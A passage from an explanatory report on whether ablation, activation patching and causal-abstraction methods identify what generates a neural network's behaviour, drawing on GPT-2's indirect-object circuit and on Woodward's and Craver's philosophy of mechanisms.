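# Whether interventions identify what generates a neural network's behaviour when many components share the work

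## The question and the terms it turns on

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and processes. Researchers can read every number in a network while it runs, and can also overwrite any of them and see how the output changes. Overwriting these numbers is called intervening, and it supplies most of the field's causal evidence, because reading them cannot show that the network uses the information they contain. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare the problem to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

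Suppose a researcher switches off one part of a network and the answer gets worse. The experiment shows that the part made a difference, but it can leave open whether the part belongs to the mechanism behind the behaviour, and whether it produced the answer when nobody was interfering. These distinctions would hardly matter if each part had a single job that it shared with no other part, but in real networks many parts tend to share a behaviour.

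### Components, logits and a test sentence

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The residual stream starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention heads carry information between positions, and a head "attends" to a position when it draws heavily on the information there. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 3.5 higher than another's is about 33 times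 as probable.

A "component" is any part of the network that a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head, a layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space (a particular pattern across many neurons). Because the residual stream is a sum, the final logits break down into one contribution per component, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher can therefore read off how much a head adds directly to a word's score, but needs an intervention to find what the head adds indirectly by changing the inputs to later components.

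The best-known test case is a small exercise in English grammar. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences of this kind:

> When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to

The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The likely mistake is "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice. Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For this sentence it is 3.34, according to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that interpretability researchers use. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off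 the Activations* (2026) examines the same model on this task and reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

Taking the difference between the two names' scores cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally, such as one that only detects that a name would fit here. But the difference also rises when damage to the network lowers the wrong name's score, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

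Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, a subset of the network's components and connections that they proposed as the mechanism. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads pass this information to the last position, where it makes a final group, the name mover heads, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. There is good evidence that they copy. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the heads' weights, the same name was among the top five candidate words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

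### One ablation and a patch in each direction

An intervention sets a component's activity to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as usual. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. In a TransformerLens example with eight prompts, the logit difference averages 3.55, of which the strongest name mover, head 9 in layer 9, directly adds 2.99. By subtraction, setting that head's output at the last position to zero should leave about 0.57, but it leaves 2.92. Later heads, including backup heads that normally contribute little, change their output when the name mover is ablated.

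Setting a head's activity to zero is also arbitrary, since later components may depend on the head's average output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying while preserving the information that it was carrying one.

Patching is more selective, replacing a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, the clean prompt can be the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer. If the researcher keeps scoring "Mary" minus "John", the corrupted run scores negative. Across the eight prompts, the average score is +3.55 for clean runs and −3.55 for corrupted runs.

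To patch from clean to corrupted, the researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activity, then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one piece of activity with the saved clean version, and lets the run finish. A common score is the fraction of the behaviour that comes back. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, divides what the patch gained by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

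$$R = \frac{d_p - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

For the indirect-object task, $d_0$ is the logit difference in the corrupted run, $d_1$ in the clean run and $d_p$ in the patched run. $R$ is zero if the patch had no effect and one if it fully restored the behaviour. In the TransformerLens example, patching the residual stream in the early layers at the second subject's position (the second "John") restores almost all of the behaviour. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where patching is effective shifts to the last one.

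That result shows where the information is but not what the network does with it, as Nanda (2023) warns about this same example in *Attribution Patching*. The network might detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated and pass that information on, or it might send the name itself to the last position and make the comparison there. Both explanations predict the same pattern of patching results, and it took further experiments to favour the first.

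Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from a run that works and trying to break it. Wang and colleagues ran the clean sentence and, one head at a time, copied in the head's activity from a version with three unrelated names, so that the change reached the logits without passing through any other attention head. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads, which turned out to be name movers, and rose sharply for two others, because those heads normally lower the right name's logit.

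Heimersheim and Nanda describe a clean-to-corrupted patch as a test of whether the patched activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a corrupted-to-clean patch as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. (Over the eight TransformerLens prompts the two directions happen to give matching averages, but only because every sentence takes a turn as the clean one and as the corrupted one. With three unrelated names that symmetry is gone.)

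The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are easy to over-read. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score AI answers, describes sufficiency as "which components alone flip the call", but "alone" is too strong. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and a late neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Patching only the neuron's value from a clean run into a corrupted run restores the answer, but that value already depends on the head's output. Such a patch finds a cross-section of the circuit and can miss everything upstream of it.

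Patching in either direction also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. If the prompts differ only in a name, components that recognise the grammar of giving will do the same thing in both runs, so no patch will detect them.

### Etiological, constitutive and generative explanation

Philosophers of science have terms for asking what these experiments explain. In 1984 Wesley Salmon distinguished two aspects of causal explanation. An etiological explanation gives the causal history of the thing to be explained, and a constitutive explanation describes the mechanism underlying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of a balloon that expands when heated. The etiological explanation is that the temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the heated molecules move faster and together press harder on the skin. Siegel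 and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, speak of explaining "from before and from within". In their example, the kidney's evolution and growth explain from before why it regulates the concentration of the blood, and the organised activity of its parts explains this from within.

A related distinction is between producing a phenomenon and underlying it. "Producing" fits best when the phenomenon is the end point of a causal process, and "underlying" when it is something the whole system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "underlying" can mean two things: being the smaller parts that make something up, or being the causal link between certain inputs and outputs. The second reading is the natural one for a neural network, and it makes the components that underlie a behaviour also steps in a process from prompt to answer. This helps explain why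 interpretability researchers move from one idea to the other.

The field's own definitions do little to show which side of Salmon's distinction its explanations fall on. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines them as causal-mechanistic explanations of a whole model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a mechanism as parts and activities organised "to produce or maintain a phenomenon", which covers both sides. Wang and colleagues say only that a circuit is "responsible for" a behaviour.

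In this report, an explanation of an output is generative if it describes, step by step, the process that produced the output. This sense of the word is unrelated to "generative AI". The generative basis of an output in a given run is the set of components whose activity produced it, together with how they produced it.

"Etiological" is the wrong name for this, because an etiological request is too easy to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a single salient difference-maker can be enough. Someone can explain a case of lung cancer by citing smoking, without knowing how smoke damages a cell. Similarly, someone can explain why GPT-2 answered "Mary" by saying that John was the one giving. Changing that one name in the prompt flips the answer, so the explanation is a true and useful piece of causal history, but it describes no process. Salmon would have asked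 for more, since he held that causes connect to effects through an unbroken chain of physical transmission. But as Siegel and Craver recount, later mechanists, including Craver, accept James Woodward's less demanding theory, on which causes are difference-makers.

Etiology also covers earlier causes, whereas a generative explanation of a network's output begins with the prompt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives as a typical etiological question how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their past. For a network, the equivalent question is how training gave it an ability.

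### One output or a general capacity

Different kinds of explanation also explain different things. One thing to explain is an event, such as GPT-2 ranking "Mary" as the most likely next word after a particular sentence. The event happened once, in one run, and some process generated it. GPT-2 also has a capacity to complete such sentences, which it keeps even when nobody is running it. Its organised parts constitute that capacity.

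Published results mostly concern the capacity, since researchers average over prompts. Averaging hides how much the prompts differ. In the eight TransformerLens sentences, the logit difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. Ablating one head lowers the mean from 3.55 to 2.92, but that drop doesn't show how much the head contributed in the sentence about Dan and Sid.

Even so, authors regularly treat patching as an answer to both questions. Millière and Buckner describe a patch that makes a model say "Paris" when the prompt asks for the capital of Germany. They take this as evidence that the patched information is "causally implicated in producing the desired result", which is a claim about an output. In the next sentence, they describe repeating the procedure over many components to identify the circuits that enable factual recall, which is a claim about a capacity. Williams and colleagues also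 begin by asking how and why networks produce their outputs, then move on to mechanisms for general phenomena.

The double reading is understandable, because the mechanism behind a capacity is normally what operates each time the system exercises it. But inferring one from the other assumes that the same components produce the behaviour on every occasion, and that they work the same way whether or not an experimenter is holding part of the network fixed. The name mover ablation already gives reason for caution about this.

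### What "distributed" can mean, and four views

When researchers say that many components share a behaviour, they may mean any of four things. The components may be substitutes, like two inputs to an OR gate, where either is enough, so corrupting only one in a clean run doesn't break the behaviour. Or they may act jointly, like inputs to an AND gate, where the behaviour requires all of them, as it requires both words in the "Nobel Peace" network. In that case, restoring only one input in a corrupted run doesn't recover the behaviour.

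Networks often store a feature, such as the grammatical number of a noun, as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. The same neurons take part in the patterns for other features, an arrangement called superposition. Millière and Buckner explain that superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. Ablating a single neuron therefore disturbs several features at once and may remove none of them, which is why directions count as components alongside neurons and attention heads.

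Last, the computation behind a behaviour may be spread across many positions in the text. The indirect-object circuit operates partly at the second "John" and partly at the end of the sentence, so a head that is essential at one position can contribute nothing at another. These patterns can occur in any combination, and this circuit also has substitute components.

Four views disagree about how much interventions can establish in such cases.

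- Making a difference is enough: if intervening on a component reliably changes the output, the component is a cause of it, and there is no deeper causal fact for the experiment to miss.
- Interventions find a mechanism's parts when influence shows up in both directions, so that changing the part changes the behaviour and engaging the behaviour changes the part (philosophers call this mutual manipulability).
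- Generation is more than making a difference, because an output can depend on something that did not produce it, and can come from something it would have managed without.
- No single basis exists to be found, since a network can be divided into parts in several legitimate ways; Williams and colleagues raise this doubt against the search for a "One True Decomposition".

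## The view that making a difference is enough

Philosophers call this view interventionism, and James Woodward is its best-known defender. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. On this view, a causal explanation of Y describes what Y depends on, well enough to work out how Y would have differed if things had been different. If Woodward is right, a researcher who knows how the answer "Mary" depends on GPT-2's components already knows what generates it.

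### What counts as an intervention

The view would fail if every manipulation counted as an intervention. A barometer's reading drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Lowering the air pressure to make the reading drop would also produce a storm, even though the reading doesn't cause storms. Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) proposes setting the dial with a random number generator instead, which makes the correlation between the reading and storms disappear.

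Woodward has also given exact conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists. An action is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- it alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes;
- it does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- it does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
- it leaves Y's other causes as they were, except those on the path from X to Y.

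Patients given a useless drug may recover because the treatment raised their hopes, an effect that does not work through the drug itself. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the dial lets a cause of storms influence the choice.

Overwriting an attention head's output meets all four conditions. The code writes one value into one place, and the researcher compares two runs of the same prompt that are identical up to that point. Ablating GPT-2's strongest name mover also changes later heads, but those heads lie on the path from the name mover to the output, so their response is part of the effect and doesn't invalidate the experiment.

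The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the definition is circular in one respect, because it uses the ideas of cause and route and so can't explain causation in non-causal terms. This also causes a practical problem in medicine, where doctors may not know all the routes by which a treatment could work, whereas a network's code lists every route.

Interventions can also distinguish systems that observation alone cannot. The encyclopedia compares two sets of equations. With numbers filled in, the first is Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, and the second is Y = 2X and Z = 7X. Both give the same Y and Z for any X. But if X is 1 and an experimenter sets Y to zero, Z falls from 7 to 1 in the first system and stays at 7 in the second. Interventionism therefore distinguishes a system that uses Y to compute Z from one that computes Y but never uses it, even though their inputs and outputs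 match.

### Parts that can change independently

Woodward's account of mechanisms starts from a definition by Machamer, Darden and Craver, on which a mechanism's parts and activities are "productive of regular changes". Woodward counts a relationship as productive if it continues to hold under at least some interventions. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it. The proportion breaks down if they stretch it too far, but within a certain range they could use the relationship to control the force.

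On this account, an acceptable model of a mechanism must describe organised parts and give each one a rule that holds under interventions. It must be possible in principle to change each rule without changing the others. The model must also show how the overall output would vary if the parts or their inputs changed.

Woodward's illustration is a block sliding down a slope of angle $\phi$, with acceleration

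$$a = g\sin\phi - \mu g\cos\phi$$

The first term comes from gravity and the second from friction. Greasing the slope changes the friction coefficient $\mu$ but not the rule for gravity. Moving the slope to a planet with weaker gravity reduces the amount of friction but doesn't change the rule that relates friction to the force pressing the surfaces together. If changing one part's rule always changed another's, Woodward would conclude that we had divided the mechanism into the wrong parts.

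Woodward's biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes certain enzymes only when there is lactose for them to digest. Without lactose, a repressor protein blocks the genes for the enzymes. When lactose arrives, a molecule formed from it disables the repressor, and the genes switch on. There is no obvious transfer of energy from that molecule to the enzymes, which is awkward for Salmon's demand for physical transmission. Yet the enzymes plainly depend on the lactose, and Woodward takes that dependence to be what "production" amounts to here. The indirect-object circuit likewise promotes "Mary" by turning the name movers away from "John". (Woodward defended the position again in *Mechanisms revisited* (2011), against Jonathan Waskan, whose account of causes he links to what actually happens in a mechanism.)

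GPT-2's heads can pass the test of independent change even though ablating one alters what others do, because the backup heads apply the same weights as before to inputs that have changed. Similarly, bacteria with a broken repressor gene make the enzymes all the time, but their enzyme genes still follow the old rule of switching on unless something blocks them. A circuit diagram would fail Woodward's test if it gave "contributes almost nothing" as the rule for a backup head. Woodward was suspicious of the box diagrams in psychology for a similar reason, since psychologists rarely showed that the boxes could change separately.

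### Why a network looks like the ideal case

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine sciences of the mind in which researchers could record and alter brain activity without limit. They point out that researchers already have this kind of access to neural networks, apart from limits on computing power.

A run of a network is the solution to a list of equations, one per component, each giving that component's value as a known function of earlier values. To intervene on a component is to replace its equation with a constant. Anyone who has the weights can compute the effect of any intervention on any set of components, as well as every step of the undisturbed run. A brain might contain a chemical signal that nobody has discovered, but a network has no undiscovered part that could have helped generate "Mary". If two networks responded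 alike, at every component, to every possible intervention, they would have the same equations and go through the same steps, so there seems to be nothing further for "generation" to refer to.

This is the best argument for the view, and it is hard to fault as a claim about the complete set of dependencies. But no experiment measures the complete set. For a single prompt, there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads that could be left on while the others are switched off. Ablating the heads one at a time tests 144 of these combinations and misses interaction effects, where one head's effect on the output depends on the state of another. An interventionist can accept that such an experiment misses much of what generates the output, as long as what it misses also consists of difference-making.

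A complete set of causal facts about a network would be no use as an explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers already know, in one obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts. They still lack a description that a person can follow. The practical problem is to say when a short algorithm faithfully describes an enormous set of equations.

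### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal answer to that problem. It requires interventions on the algorithm to match corresponding interventions on the network.

The researcher begins by guessing an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Those results are its two intermediate variables, First and Second.

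The alignment then assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlaps, and gives a rule for translating the group's activity into a value of the variable. Neurons that belong to no group are left out of the description. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to the variable First and the other four to Second.

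The test is an interchange intervention, the term for a patch in causal abstraction. It needs a base input and a source input. Suppose the base is two triangles followed by two squares, so both pairs match, and the source is a triangle and a square followed by the same again, so neither pair matches. The correct output is True in both cases. If the algorithm runs on the base but First is given the value it has on the source, the first pair counts as unmatched and the second as matched, so the output becomes False. When the hand-built network runs on the base and the four neurons for First are overwritten with their activity on the source, it also outputs False, even though neither input produces False by itself.

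In symbols, the requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network $N$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and the hand-built network meets this condition for all 6,561 pairs of base and source when one variable is swapped, and for all 531,441 combinations when both variables are swapped from separate sources.

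Trained networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If each intervention used the same input as both base and source, the swap would change nothing, and the score would just measure how often the network and the algorithm agree without intervention.

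*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this settling where the network represents each variable. The alignment ties a variable to a particular group of neurons, so where a variable appears to be represented depends a good deal on which alignments a researcher allows.

### Features shared between neurons

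Requiring each variable to have its own neurons is too strict for most trained networks. Suppose a network stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, by putting $a + b$ in one neuron and $a - b$ in another. We want to replace $a$ in the base run with its value from the source run, without changing $b$.

| Run | Activity of the two neurons | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Source | (7, 3) | 5 | 2 |
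| Base with the first neuron patched | (7, 2) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Base with the direction for $a$ patched | (6, 4) | 5 | 1 |

Half the sum of the two activities gives $a$, and half their difference gives $b$. Patching the first neuron therefore makes both values wrong, including $b$, which should not have changed. By Woodward's conditions, this is a valid intervention on the neuron but not on $a$, because it also changes $b$, another possible cause of the output.

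The activity of the pair equals $a(1, 1) + b(1, -1)$, so $a$ lies along the direction $(1, 1)$. The researcher should swap only the part of the activity that lies along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + u\,\big(u \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big), \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The source differs from the base by (3, 1), and the part of that difference along $u$ is (2, 2). Adding it to (4, 2) gives (6, 4), which decodes to $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. If later layers multiply $a$ by $b$, the output is 5, as the algorithm predicts for this swap. Patching the first neuron instead would give 11.25.

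In a real network nobody knows the direction beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds it by training:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many dimensions to give each variable.
2. A rotation, at first arbitrary, re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates.
3. For many pairs of base and source, the researcher computes what the algorithm would output after a swap, makes the same swap in the network's rotated coordinates, rotates back and lets the run finish.
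4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.
5. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in training.

When Geiger and colleagues train a network on the shape task, its weights give no visible clue to the algorithm, but the algorithm does describe the network under a suitable rotation. Finding such a rotation is a real advance over patching neurons one by one. However, the training that finds it rewards a direction only for producing the right outputs after a swap, regardless of whether the network uses that direction when no swap is made.

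### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires maps to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
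- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding, but they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

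Unlimited maps cause trouble because, if a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute from it any variable the algorithm requires. After the swap, the map can pick out a pattern of activity that happens to make the network give the required output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be capable of producing each answer.

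The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. For the alignment map, they trained a reversible neural network of up to eight layers. It reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. An untrained model has no mechanism for identifying indirect objects, so a perfect score can't be evidence that a model has one.

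The same thing happened on a small scale with the equality task, where the most complex map scored over 80% on a randomly initialised network. One algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer, was an exception and stayed near 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried. A map that exists in principle may still be hard to train, and they suspect that theirs lacked the capacity, since the network does seem to encode the object.

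### What could justify a restriction

The natural reply is that researchers should restrict the maps. Linear maps, the kind that distributed alignment search uses, came close to perfect alignment only with the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. Researchers can also demand that a map generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. (Ordinary held-out examples are not a strict enough test, since the complicated maps did well on those.)

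But an interventionist needs a reason for the restriction beyond the fact that it excludes cases that are awkward for the view. The usual reason is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions or flat subspaces. There is evidence that some features don't fit this hypothesis. Also, if causal abstraction relies on the hypothesis, it can't test it without assuming part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map's closer match with performance favours the hypothesis, but say they can't formalise the intuition. They also found that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task itself.

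The architecture gives a somewhat better reason to look for directions first. Attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next component can read a direction in one step, but not a code that takes eight layers to decipher. Some features may still not be directions, because an MLP can decode more complicated patterns after its first step.

Linearity doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The new neuron registers whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the model also has a direction for grammatical number, which has the value −0.5 for singular subjects and triggers "are" when it is above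 zero. The gender and number values are then (−1, −0.5) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman next to the counter". Patching from the second sentence into the first, along the diagonal between the two directions, gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". It looks as though the subject's gender controls the verb, even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

In trained models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" in subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. (There is a related dispute about whether patching a subspace can activate pathways that are normally dormant.)

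An interventionist has a good answer to the thought experiment. Changing the gender neuron by itself has no effect, so a finer intervention exposes the parasite. The thought experiment shows that we can't infer a mechanism from a high score, but it doesn't refute interventionism as a theory of causation.

The answer assumes, however, that the neuron and the number direction are the right things to vary separately. An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why that assumption matters. One circuit checks whether its first two inputs match, checks whether the other two match, and compares the results. A second circuit records whether the first two inputs match, but it computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step and outputs it, so the record has no effect on the output. Yet a reversible translation turns the second circuit into the first, because comparing the record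 with the final answer recovers whether the other two inputs match. Under this translation, changing only the first comparison in the first circuit amounts to changing both the record and the final answer in the second, so the record is part of a cause even though changing it alone has no effect on the second circuit's output.

Woodward's requirement of independent change may help to choose between such descriptions. Editing the weights that feed the gender neuron changes one rule if the parts are "gender" and "number", but two rules if the parts are diagonal mixtures of them. That favours the unmixed parts, provided that editing one neuron's weights counts as a basic change. A defender of the mixtures could instead count a coordinated edit to both sets of weights as basic. Ruling that out requires facts beyond the pattern of dependence, such as how the network physically stores its weights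 or how training adjusts them.

### What patching supports on Pearl's hierarchy

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that interpretability is about causes but argue that its claims often outrun its evidence. They use a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. It has three rungs, which they illustrate with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

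- **Association:** does some internal activity correlate with refusal?
- **Intervention:** does changing that activity change how often the model refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where the model gave harmful help, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Ablation and patching are interventions, the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. They show that changing some components shifts the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Researchers often go on to call those components "the mechanism", which implies that the behaviour depended on them and that no others would have produced it. These are counterfactual claims, which belong on the third rung, and evidence from one rung does not settle questions on the next.

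In a pilot study of 50 papers containing 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the papers' methods supported. The figure depends on how they ranked common verbs. For instance, they count "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, though many researchers may mean less by it. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a sign of unsettled terminology and don't suggest that the papers' findings are unreliable.

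Part of the objection is weaker for networks. Counterfactuals are hard to establish in medicine because nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt on the same weights with one head removed. This seems to provide the comparison that Joshi and colleagues say necessity requires, between the actual output for one specific input and the output without the component. They reply that such a comparison needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed, and they list as an open question when patching a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual. The network's own equations look like the required model for claims about components, but the objection stands for claims about concepts such as honesty, because nobody has the equations for those.

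Uniqueness is harder to establish on any rung. Showing that one set of components can shift the output doesn't rule out other sets that would do so equally well, and researchers who enumerated candidate algorithms have found many that fit a single network. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. An interventionist can likewise say that if rival accounts of which heads matter really differ, some further intervention will separate them. But the two matching circuits, once translated, agree under every intervention, so no experiment of this kind could favour one description over the other.

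## The view that interventions find a mechanism's parts

On the constitutive view, well-designed interventions show which components belong to the mechanism behind a behaviour, whether or not they also show how it produced a particular output. A researcher may be able to identify these components without proving that one description of the network is uniquely correct.

The mechanism for a behaviour may include only some of the system's parts. The usual example is *C. elegans*, a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. A sensory neuron called ALML responds to the touch, and the signal travels through other neurons to the muscles. Many of the worm's other cells play no part in this response, so the view needs a test to distinguish them from the cells that do.

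### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver proposed such a test in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it, a component's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if:

- the component is a part of the system that shows the behaviour;
- in the conditions that the explanation is about, some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour;
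- in those same conditions, some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity.

The two directions exclude different things. Blood flow in the brain rises when someone performs a mental task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them from performing it. Craver therefore excluded blood flow from the mechanism, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) recount in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The heartbeat is excluded for the opposite reason. Stopping the heart would stop the task, but starting the task doesn't make the heart beat. In a neural network, information that a researcher can read but the network never uses is excluded for the same reason as blood flow.

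Philosophers disagree about what a failed test means. According to Craver and colleagues, a component that fails the test in both directions is irrelevant, while the relevance of one that passes in only one direction is undecided. But blood flow passes the test in only one direction, so on this reading Craver had no grounds for excluding it. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the original theory only makes sense if its conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

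### Why nobody can change the whole by itself

The third condition, which requires an intervention on the behaviour that changes a part, raised a more serious problem. By Woodward's definition, an intervention on one thing must not change its supposed effect by a separate route. But the worm's backing away consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so whatever changes the behaviour must also change some of that activity.

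Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than its target. This is usually an accident that a better instrument might avoid. But it is unavoidable when the target is a mechanism's overall behaviour, as Craver and colleagues acknowledge, because that behaviour consists of the activity of the mechanism's parts. For example, when GPT-2 completes a sentence with "Mary", nobody could change that behaviour without changing the activity of at least one component.

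In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter considered three ways to interpret such an experiment. The change in the whole might cause the change in the part, or the reverse. Both interpretations require causation between a thing and its own part, which most philosophers in this debate reject. (In an example from David Lewis, saying a whole sentence doesn't cause the saying of its first half.) Third, the experimenter might cause both changes, but then the experiment isn't an intervention on the whole with respect to the part.

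Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change whatever makes it up. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, reports the criticism that this lets us attribute effects to wholes when only their parts have them. For example, we could attribute an effect to an entire layer of GPT-2 when it comes from one head.

### Matched experiments and causal betweenness

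Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but deny that scientists were ever doing so. They redescribe the behaviour as a process that starts with, for example, a touch on the worm's head and ends with the worm reversing. On their account, the apparent intervention on the whole is an intervention on the start of this process, which is separate from the component's activity and can cause it in the ordinary way.

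They then propose a set of "matched interlevel experiments", which are together enough to show that a component belongs to the mechanism:

- **Recording:** start the process, and check that the component becomes active as the process runs to its end.
- **Silencing:** start the process while suppressing the component, and check that the end changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation:** activate the component directly, and check that the end occurs.
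- **Matching:** make sure that the activity in the silencing and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the recorded activity, and in an overlapping range.

The matching condition is there because a neuron can be "active" in very different ways. A touch might make a neuron fire in bursts, while an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second. An experimenter might also overstimulate a neuron until it dies. Touching the worm with a hair makes the neuron fire faster too, but no amount of touching will kill the neuron, so its firing isn't part of a mechanism by which touch kills neurons.

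If a component passes, the touch causes its activity and its activity causes the reversal. Craver and colleagues call this causal betweenness, and they argue that being part of a mechanism is just being causally between the mechanism's start and end. They also hold that causes produce their effects through a continuous process, and that responses to interventions are only evidence of this production. So although they rely on interventions, they are closer than this suggests to the view that generating an effect is more than making a difference to it.

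### The experiments on a name mover head

Two of these experiments are already standard in interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, lists ablation as the test of necessity and clean-to-corrupted patching as the test of sufficiency. Researchers can run all of the experiments on GPT-2's strongest name mover, head 9 in layer 9.

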